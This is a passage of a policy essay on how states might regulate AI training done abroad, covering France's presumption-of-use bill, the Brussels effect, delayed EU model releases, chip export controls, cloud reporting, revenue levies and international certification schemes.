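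Authors can rarely prove what happened in a foreign data centre, so legislators have looked for rules that require less proof. The mildest is a disclosure requirement, such as the EU's public summary of training content or California's transparency law, but a developer with something to hide has an incentive to describe its data vaguely.

A stronger option is to presume that a developer used a work unless the developer shows otherwise. *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels* (Darcos, Evren and colleagues, 2025) would do this in France. National talks between rightsholders and AI companies had failed to produce an agreement, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*. The Sénat passed the bill in April 2026, and an Assemblée nationale committee left it unchanged that June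 (*Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026).

The presumption needs a trigger, which Rättzén's draft clause lacked. Under the French bill, a single indication ("indice") that makes the use plausible ("vraisemblable") is enough. The patent presumption in TRIPS requires more, such as a probable use that the owner has tried and failed to confirm.

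The main argument for the presumption is that the developer has evidence that the author lacks. A company with a searchable dataset can check it for a novel in minutes, whereas the novelist might spend years on a lawsuit to find out. The presumption would also give developers a reason to keep better records, which the provenance audits suggest they need.

The objection is that it would make companies pay for things they did not do. Thevenot (2026), a member of the Assembly, called the standard of proof particularly low in *Amendement N° AC15* and proposed requiring several serious and consistent indications. *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. *Amendement N°AC6* (Bothorel, 2026) would have required several circumstances together, including the lack of any documentation showing that the provider had excluded the work.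 The committee rejected both of Bothorel's proposals.

The Bayes example shows that this worry is justified. If a court accepted a flag from a test like Banaei and colleagues' basic one as a sufficient indication, and the developer had used 10% of the works in question, about 70% of the presumptions would be wrong. A developer with complete records could rebut them, but a small firm that had fine-tuned somebody else's model could not if the law treated it as the provider, because it never had the original data. Thevenot's version seems the better balance because it would reduce false presumptions, though it would put authors at some disadvantage. Bothorel's exemption would protect providers too much, because a provider can publish an accurate summary that doesn't mention a particular novel.

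A developer might also rebut the presumption with a statistical test. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes one for showing that a model was not trained on a collection of documents. Two models that were not trained on the documents tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict, and training one of the models on them makes the rankings less similar. In one experiment with Wikipedia articles, the correlation between two models' rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.25 after one of them was trained on the articles.

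Shetty and colleagues start with a reference model that was not trained on the collection. They train a copy of it on the collection, while also training the copy to imitate the suspect model. If the suspect model's ranking is significantly closer to the original reference model's than to the copy's, the suspect model probably was not trained on the collection. The test worked on every dataset they tried and can use as few as 100 documents. It might help a developer answer a newspaper's claim that a model was trained on its articles, but it would be harder to use against a similar claim from a novelist with one book.

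However, the French presumption may do little about training abroad. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, the law that governs a copyright claim also determines the presumptions and burden of proof. If a developer copied a French novel only in Texas, American law would probably govern that copying, and the French presumption would not apply. France would have to apply the presumption to the sale of the model, so that developers selling in France had to account for their training data, wherever they trained the model. That would be a national condition of sale on top of the AI Act, and a developer could challenge it as inconsistent with the EU's common rules.

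## Whether developers comply, change the product or leave the market

The last premise of the market-access argument is that developers will choose to comply. Even if a state's rule on training is lawful and the state can check compliance, developers may prefer to sell a different product there, risk the fine or stay away.

### When one market's rules spread

Companies sometimes follow one large market's rules everywhere. Apple, for example, switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Bradford (2012) named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* and argued that the EU can export its standards without treaties or other countries' cooperation. She listed five conditions for the effect to occur in a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021).

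National rules can make developers of models trained abroad comply only if the market is too large for them to skip. The EU market is usually large enough, but Britain, which has the stricter copyright law, is a much smaller market.

The state must also be able to enforce its rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes the EU's record on privacy as mixed. By the end of 2021, regulators had issued 990 fines and penalties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. But an Irish civil liberties group found that Ireland, where several of the largest American companies have their European headquarters, had left 98% of the major cases referred to it unresolved. Enforcing a training rule is even harder, because most of the evidence is abroad.

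Bradford's third condition is the political will to set strict rules, which the EU has shown more often than the United States. The fourth is that the rule must apply to something that can't easily move. Capital can leave a strict country, but consumers mostly stay. A rule on training within a country therefore fails this condition, while a rule on sales to its residents largely meets it. Business customers are less tied to one country than consumers are. A bank, for example, could use a forbidden model through its New York office.

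The fifth condition is non-divisibility, which means it is impractical or too expensive to make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else. Bradford thinks this condition best explains why some rules spread and others don't.

The market-access argument doesn't depend on a Brussels effect, in which companies follow one market's strict rules worldwide, because developers only have to comply for the models they sell in the strict country. But if training can't be split by market, a developer that complies there will probably comply everywhere.

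### Why training is hard to divide

Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish changes early in a product's development from changes near the end. Tesla made a late change when Europe revised its rules on driver assistance, using a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe but not elsewhere. A chatbot company can similarly block song lyrics in its outputs for users in Germany, whom it can usually identify easily from their internet addresses.

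If a British rule barred developers from training on a novel, a developer would have to leave the novel out before training, which would change the model for everyone, or train a second model for British users. It couldn't remove the novel's influence from the weights for those users only.

One training run can satisfy two rules if one is stricter than the other. For example, leaving out websites that have opted out under EU law breaks no American law. But some rules are incompatible. If two countries each required medical models to learn from local patients' records and forbade those records to leave, no run in a single data centre could satisfy both. The developer would need two models, or distributed training of the kind that Iacob and colleagues tested on very small models.

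### An example with four choices

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 billion in profit worldwide, on a turnover of $20 billion. A strict country then requires licences for all protected works in the training data. The figures are invented:

- The licences cost $100 million.
- Some owners refuse, so a compliant model is slightly worse and earns 2% less wherever the developer sells it.
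- A second training run costs $400 million.
- The fine for breaking the rule is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million, and the developer puts the chance of paying it at 75%.

| Choice | Cost if the strict country provides $1 billion of the profit | Cost if it provides $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Train one compliant model for the world | 100 + 2% of 10,000 = $300 million | $300 million |
| Train a second model for the strict country | 400 + 100 + 2% of 1,000 = $520 million | $504 million |
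| Sell the original model and risk the fine | 75% of 600 = $450 million | $450 million |
| Withdraw | $1,000 million | $200 million |

Under the same rule, the developer complies worldwide to keep the larger market but leaves the smaller one. With these figures, it will comply to stay in a country only if that country provides more than $300 million of the profit.

The result also depends on how much the missing data reduces revenue. If a compliant model earned 5% less, selling one model worldwide would cost $600 million, and training a second model for the larger market would cost $550 million. Risking the fine would then be cheapest, at $450 million. If the fine were certain, the developer would train the second model, and the rule would not spread beyond the strict country.

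Weak verification has a similar effect. With the original 2% loss, if the chance of a fine drops to 40%, the expected fine falls to $240 million, and breaking the rule becomes cheaper than following it, even in the larger market. But this calculation understates the risk in the EU, where the Commission can also order a model off the market.

The developer might save money by distilling the second model from the first. Distillation would also get around a rule that covered only the second model's own dataset.

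The EU combines a large market with an opt-out rule that is fairly cheap to follow. Britain has a smaller market, and requiring licences for training done abroad would cost developers more, a combination that would be the most likely to make them leave.

### Two forecasts for AI rules

In 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft without specific duties for general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of it would spread beyond the EU, especially rules on medical devices and on software for managing workers. They thought rules on some general-purpose models were also likely to spread, depending on whether the final Act covered those models and whether compliance required changes to pre-training.

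Some of the evidence comes from privacy law. In one study, 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans. This suggests that companies may extend a rule to more users when doing so costs little. It is weaker evidence about training rules, because leaving out useful data could make the model worse for every customer.

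In the academic article *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. They treat regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, companies comply, evade it or leave, and the government tolerates the evasion or enforces harder. Governments also compete with one another, and AI matters too much to their security and industrial policy for them to simply accept another government's rules. The United States, for example, dropped several federal AI safety measures in January 2025. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", with countries insisting on their own rules for matters such as training data and cooperating selectively elsewhere. They add that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules.

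American pressure on the EU's digital laws since then supports this view of governments. The prediction that companies will have to build a separate model for each jurisdiction is less convincing for copyright. A developer can follow the EU's opt-out rule everywhere without breaking American law, and it is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model just for Britain. Separate models make more sense for China, which has strict controls on training data and a market large enough to support its own developers.

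### Delayed releases in Europe

The best evidence on what developers do comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% (about 41 models) arrived late or not at all, compared with 7% (about 26) in the UK (Figueiredo, 2026).

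Most of the delays caused by regulation were due to the GDPR. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though it warned that enforcement could change this. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, after the study period ended. Britain kept a data protection law very close to the GDPR when it left the EU, which may be why it had delays even though it had no AI Act.

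Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly blame EU regulation when they hold back products. The problem appears smaller than they suggest, since nearly nine in ten models reached the EU without a delay.

Several well-known products arrived in the EU after a few months:

- Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information.
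- Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and released them there in spring 2025.
- Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 after a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. It launched a limited version in March 2025 and said that it had not used EU users' data to train the underlying model.

Of these cases, Meta's assistant comes closest to a training rule working as intended, because Meta left out the disputed data so that it could enter the market. Apple's delay had nothing to do with training.

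Meta also withheld a model from the EU in 2024. According to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of the likely effects of changing British copyright law, Meta cancelled the EU release of its "frontier Llama model" and cited unpredictable regulation. ActuIA reports that Meta suspended the launch of its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta stayed in the EU market and continued to offer text-only Llama models there.

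Surveys of smaller firms are harder to interpret. The British assessment cites a technology trade body's survey in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) appears to describe the same survey and adds that 44% of small American companies also reported delays due to regulation. The gap is about 16 percentage points, and the survey does not show how much of it comes from copyright.

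### Who signed the EU's code

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to respect opt-outs wherever they run their crawlers, so the list of signatories gives some indication of which developers will accept conditions on training. By August 2025, it included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Meta stayed in the EU market but refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign.

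For the signatories, this looks like a small Brussels effect, because American customers also get a model trained without the European websites that opted out. But some of these companies had already said that their crawlers followed robots.txt, so the code may have committed them to an existing practice more than it changed how they trained their models.

### Keeping the revenue while avoiding the rule

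A company could also try to earn money in Europe while arguing that its AI is never used there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes several ways to do this under the AI Act. For example, a model in Texas might assess job applicants for a French employer. A person in Texas would read the model's assessment and send the employer only a decision. The Act covers foreign AI systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, partly to prevent such arrangements, but the company could argue that the employer had received a human decision rather than an AI output.

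Yew and colleagues present this as a possibility and had little evidence of firms doing it. It would suit recruitment or credit scoring better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's customers want to use the model themselves.

### Providers with no local office

If a foreign company ignores a rule, the state may have no local office or assets to act against. Italy has tried to regulate two foreign chatbot providers. One was OpenAI, which Italy's privacy regulator ordered in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU at the time, but it wanted Italian customers.

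In December 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome overturned the fine in early 2026. ActuIA reports that Italy no longer had jurisdiction because Ireland had become the lead authority for OpenAI in February 2024. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

DeepSeek, by contrast, denied that European law applied to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores in January 2025, around the time of the regulator's order against it. App stores give a state some leverage over a provider with no local presence, because Apple and Google have businesses in Italy to protect. But they don't control access to DeepSeek's website, and they can't recall model weights it has already published.

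The threat of losing a market has even less effect on a company with no customers there. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs scraped from the web. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, saying it had no place of business or customers in the EU.

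### Weights that anyone can download

A market-access rule depends on someone selling the model. If a developer publishes the weights for free, it may earn almost nothing from users in the strict country, so it loses very little by leaving. Leaving also doesn't remove the model, because anyone with the weights can copy them to another website.

Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, but it allowed them to use products that others had built with the models. A start-up in Lyon therefore could not lawfully build on the models, while a competitor in Texas could build the same product and sell it in France. The licence did not prevent a determined European from downloading a copy.

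Open-source developers still have some duties under the AI Act, including having a copyright policy. These duties may influence a company that sells other products in Europe, but they have little effect on an anonymous group or a foreign laboratory with no European business.

A state can instead regulate the local companies that host the files, rent out computers to run the model or build it into products. Banks and hospitals have reputations and assets to protect, so they will probably avoid a model they know is unlawful. A private user with a capable computer is much harder to reach. A training rule can therefore keep a downloadable model out of much of the regulated economy while individuals in the country can still use it.

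If Britain held these local companies responsible, it would burden firms that made none of the decisions about training data, as Getty's reading of the import rules would.

### Britain's assessment of a licence requirement

The British assessment, published in March 2026, considers a rule similar to the one in the four-choice example. Under its "Option 1", developers would need licences for all protected works used in training, and models trained abroad would have to meet the same standard before anyone could offer them in Britain. The government could do this by changing the law on importing infringing copies or by setting a condition of sale like the EU's.

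It concludes that some overseas developers might delay or withdraw their leading models if licences cost too much compared with their British revenue. This would leave businesses with fewer or less capable models, and British start-ups could lose the models their products are built on. Authors would receive no extra payment for a withdrawn model, even if its developer kept training it abroad on their books.

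The assessment acknowledges that it has little evidence about how developers would respond. It does not estimate the costs and benefits in money or choose a preferred option. The UK government says there is limited evidence comparing licence costs with British revenue, two of the figures that determine the result in the four-choice example. The assessment's main precedent for withdrawal is Meta's Llama decision, which was not a response to a licence requirement. It also notes that leading developers have not left the EU because of the AI Act's transparency rules, though such rules are much cheaper to follow than a licence requirement.

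The assessment also uses OECD estimates to value AI adoption at £55–140 billion for the British economy in 2030. That range is the possible benefit of all adoption, not the amount Britain would lose if some developers left. Two think tanks disagree about how full licensing would affect adoption. The Centre for British Progress predicts large damage, while the Social Market Foundation expects adoption to continue "apace" whatever Britain decides.

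According to the assessment, the world market for AI training datasets was worth about £2.2 billion in 2024, roughly 1% of global investment in AI. This figure is a poor guide to whether developers could afford to license all their training data, because they currently take much of it from the web without paying.

The assessment identifies no training of leading general-purpose models in British data centres, so Britain has little such training to lose. The larger risk is losing access to the finished models. That risk would shrink if American courts required licences for training material, because developers would then have to pay for much of the same material at home, and complying with Britain's rule would add less to their costs.

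## Reaching foreign training through chips, levies and agreements

A state that judges foreign models one by one has to find out what happened in data centres abroad, and developers may withhold their models if meeting its conditions is too expensive. Governments have other ways to influence training abroad. They can restrict the chips that developers need, charge a levy on sales in their own market wherever the model was trained, or agree on common rules with other governments so that developers gain less by moving.

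### American control of chips abroad

US export law can apply to goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under American law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, and nearly all advanced AI chips qualify. A Malaysian company that passes such chips to a neighbouring company may therefore need a US licence. Few other countries have this kind of power. The Netherlands has some because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Britain on its own could not stop a developer in Texas or Singapore from buying those chips.

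In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing worldwide. Buyers in 18 allied countries would have faced few limits, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have remained barred. Most other countries, including India, Singapore and Poland, would each have had a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, though approved companies could have obtained more.

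The rule would also have required developers to get a licence before sending a closed model's weights to many countries if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt. The rule covered some models trained abroad by treating weights produced on controlled American chips as a product of those chips. Patent law similarly lets the owner of a patented process block imports of products made directly by that process.

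Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The formal withdrawal, which removed the special category for model weights, came only in November 2026. The United States still controls the chips that foreign developers train on, but it has given up this attempt to control the resulting models.

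The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which withdrew the old rule, focuses on who uses the chips. It requires a licence to send chips to data centres anywhere in the world that supply a large amount of computing to Chinese companies, or to customers based in Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The Bureau decides applications case by case. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which it does not consider a comparable threat.

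A large amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Those chips, running at a third of their peak speed, could repeat the Covenant-72B run in about three weeks but would need more than twelve years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers much more than leading training runs.

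According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. It is less clear whether the chips would count together if a customer rented 700 from each of 20 unrelated companies and connected them with its own software, using a method like DiLoCo.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A government that tolerates evasion risks American restrictions on its exports and worse access to chips, so the rule puts pressure on countries that host data centres as well as the companies that run them.

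Congress may go further. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing support in both parties for tighter controls.

Chip controls can stop a training run before it starts, even if the developer has no interest in American customers. But a licensing officer can check who is buying the chips and how many they want far more easily than whether the buyer will train on pirated novels. The US government also has little reason to use chip controls to enforce British or European copyright standards.

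Restricting a country's access to chips also encourages it to make its own, and the restrictions lose their leverage once those chips are good enough. Defenders of the controls can fairly answer that this takes years. Alibaba and ByteDance would probably not have moved training to South-East Asia in 2025 if Chinese chips had been an adequate substitute.

### Reports from cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can therefore notice large training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of such runs, check them and report them to the government, much as banks report suspicious payments.

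The cloud company would first confirm who the customer is. It would then estimate the amount of computing:

C = n × p × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak number of operations per second, u is the share of that peak it achieves, and t is the time in seconds. For example, 40,000 H100s with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at a third of that peak for 90 days, perform about 10²⁶ operations. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing. Traffic between chips and other signs would help them judge whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one. A customer might hide a large run by splitting it between several cloud companies, so Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of computing as well as the total.

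None of this reveals what data the developer is training on. A cloud company cannot currently verify the dataset without seeing the customer's code and data, and Heim and colleagues consider that access unacceptable. Reports could support a safety rule that applies above a certain amount of computing, but a novelist could not learn from them whether a model was trained on her book.

Even when the aim is safety, a threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ operations of training. A model trained with only 10²⁴ might match that ability by making many attempts at each question during use.

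Heim and colleagues warn that if one country requires reports, customers and cloud companies may shift to countries that don't, and that the requirement would "push malicious actors and high-risk projects into jurisdictions with lower scrutiny". By the logic of the pollution studies, the movement of malicious actors and high-risk projects is the more serious worry. Developers with something to hide, whom the government most wants to know about, have the most reason to move because they gain a lot by avoiding a report. An honest developer has little reason to move because it gains very little.

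They propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which coordinates national rules against money laundering. They doubt that every state would cooperate, since some might use light oversight to attract business, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. For customers in allied countries, they suggest the cloud company could report to the ally's government, which would reduce conflicts over privacy.

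The United States began building such a system in 2023. President Biden's order on AI required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Cloud Security Act, introduced by two members of Congress in June 2026, is much weaker. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. The November export rule is stricter on one point, since data centres now have to check whether their customers have Chinese owners.

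### A charge on sales

A state can also charge developers a share of what they earn from its residents, regardless of where the training took place. A developer that trained in Delhi and one that trained in Texas would owe India the same percentage, so neither could reduce this charge by moving its training elsewhere.

Such a charge suits small markets. The imaginary developer in the four-choice example left the country that provided $200 million of its profit, because complying would have cost more than that. Its turnover is twice its profit, so a charge of 2% of local turnover would cost it $8 million there and $40 million in the country that provided $1 billion of profit, and it would stay in both. The state would need the developer's sales figures, which tax authorities know how to check, but it wouldn't need evidence about the dataset.

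Copyright law has used charges like this for decades. Many European countries add a levy to the price of blank discs, hard drives and phones because people use them to copy music and films at home. The levy applies to devices made in Asia as well as those made locally, and collecting societies distribute the money to rightsholders.

An Indian government working paper proposes a blanket licence for AI training that copyright owners could not opt out of. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) calls the paper probably the most comprehensive attempt of its kind. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a new central body, CRCAT, and owners would have to register their works to receive anything. According to the Indian news site Storyboard18, royalties would fall due only once a developer commercialised its model. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for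 AI in India* adds that some obligations would be retrospective, so companies might owe money for models they have already trained.

The committee behind the paper rejected both the free exception technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing creators wanted, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

A royalty on revenue does not automatically reach models trained abroad, because the developer pays when it commercialises the model but still pays for the use of works in training. Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told the Delhi High Court that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on overseas servers. The company is challenging part of a ruling in a suit by the news agency ANI. If it succeeds on that argument,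 a developer that trained in Texas could argue that it owes nothing because it used no works in India. The government could avoid this by making the sale itself the reason for the charge.

In July 2026 the same court found that an injunction against ChatGPT would harm Indian users and AI development, and that developers could not afford to build language models if they needed licences from many sources. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* presents these findings as a disagreement with the working paper. But with a single compulsory licence from one body, developers would not have to negotiate with each source separately, though they would still have to pay.

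India has not turned the proposal into law. The government had promised a second working paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that nobody had prepared it yet. The Brazilian Senate's bill would also make commercial developers pay, but it lets copyright owners refuse the use of their work.

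The Indian scheme takes away an author's right to say no. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* also objects that it creates new legal rights without analysing the duties that come with them. A defender could reply that an author can rarely enforce a right to refuse when the copying happens in Virginia and nobody can detect it, so she gives up little and gets paid. This reply works for most novelists but is less convincing for a large newspaper that already sells licences to AI companies.

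CRCAT would find it hard to share out the money, because it could not tell from a developer's turnover whose works the developer had used. It could pay every registered owner a little, including many whose works no developer had used, or it could ask for dataset records and face the verification problem again. The registration requirement may also conflict with the Berne Convention, which does not let countries make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities. India could argue that registration is only a way for CRCAT to know where to send the money.

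If ten countries each imposed such a charge at 2% of worldwide revenue, a developer would owe 20% of its worldwide revenue. It would owe only 2% of what it earned in those countries if each charged 2% of local revenue instead. American officials might see even a charge on local revenue as another digital services tax and threaten tariffs again.

A charge on sales has little effect on a developer that gives its model weights away, although a state could charge local companies that make money from those weights. Such a charge is also useless for most safety rules, because paying it does not make a dangerous model safer.

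### Certification, recognition and harmonisation

Developers have a reason to move only while national rules differ, so governments could try to narrow the differences. The most detailed proposal for doing this in AI, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), concerns safety. It suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies.

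1. The organisation sets minimum standards. For example, countries might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the companies behind them and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
2. It checks whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.
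4. In a stronger version, a country must impose these bans to be certified itself.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. A country that punishes an offender loses some of its own trade, so each member would rather leave the punishment to others. If members must impose the bans to keep their certificates, any that don't will lose access to the other members' markets.

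Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that does not meet international safety standards. Trager and colleagues also cite the FATF, whose figures show that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that the FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

If countries were certified, an importing state could rely on the foreign regulator instead of inspecting foreign datasets itself, and developers would not have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors. But the import ban would be so broad that it would cover even a car designed with the help of an uncertified model, and customs officers could not tell from looking at the car that such a model had been used.

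The ban would also shut out careful developers in uncertified countries, a problem similar to one of the faults in the first American shrimp ban. Trager and colleagues argue that the exceptions in trade law for health and national security would cover the ban. Their argument is plausible for models that could help someone build a weapon, but much less so for models trained on unlicensed novels.

Under mutual recognition, states keep different rules and accept each other's as good enough. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences if the requirements behind them meet international minimum standards. For AI training, Britain might admit any model whose developer had followed the EU's opt-out rule or paid into India's scheme. The states need to agree on a minimum, because otherwise a developer could train in the state with the weakest rule and sell in all of them. They also have to keep trusting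 each other. Heim and colleagues recount how the EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

Harmonised copyright exceptions would go further by giving every participating country the same rule on copying for training. The EU has largely done this among its members. The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 is a global precedent. It requires its members to let organisations make accessible copies of books for blind people and send them across borders. Far less money was at stake than in AI training, and few governments wanted to be seen opposing the treaty. A common rule on AI training would require either Japan to give up an exception it chose deliberately or British authors to give up the licence requirement they have just defended.

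| Agreement | What a developer gains by moving between members | What happens to outsiders | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Little, if the minimum standards are high enough | They lose access to members' markets, and perhaps to chips | Members give up trade with outsiders |
| Mutual recognition | The difference between the strictest rule and the agreed minimum | Each member decides for itself | States have to trust foreign regulators |
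| Harmonised exceptions | Nothing on copyright | Nothing, unless members add a condition of sale | States disagree about what the rule should be |

### If the United States stays out

All of these agreements would be much weaker without the United States. An agreement on copyright exceptions that left it out would not change the law where most training happens.

Certification would have a more serious problem, because under the strict version Japan could join only by banning American AI, including the models its own companies build on. The requirement was meant to hold the group together, but it would give countries a good reason not to join. Members also couldn't threaten to withhold chips from the United States, which designs most of them, though members with chip factories or chipmaking machines would have some leverage.

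Trager and colleagues recognise a version of this danger. If a key state left the strict agreement, it might set off a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement. The same reasoning applies to a key state that never joined.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start a regime and use trade policy to draw in the rest. This could work without the United States if the members' combined market is large enough. The imaginary developer that left one country would comply with a common rule shared by five such countries, because together they would be worth $1 billion to it. But if each country had its own standard, it might have to pay for five sets of changes and could decide to leave them all.

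Importing states therefore have a reason to recognise each other's conditions whatever the United States does. A group of them could require developers in Texas to respect opt-outs without any change in American law. The group would still face the threat of American tariffs, but the United States would risk more trade in a dispute with the whole group than with Britain alone. The requirement would have less influence on Chinese developers, whose main market is at home.

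Pooling markets also does nothing about a dangerous model that a company outside the group uses only internally. Unless the members control the company's chips, they need the government where the company trains its models to cooperate.
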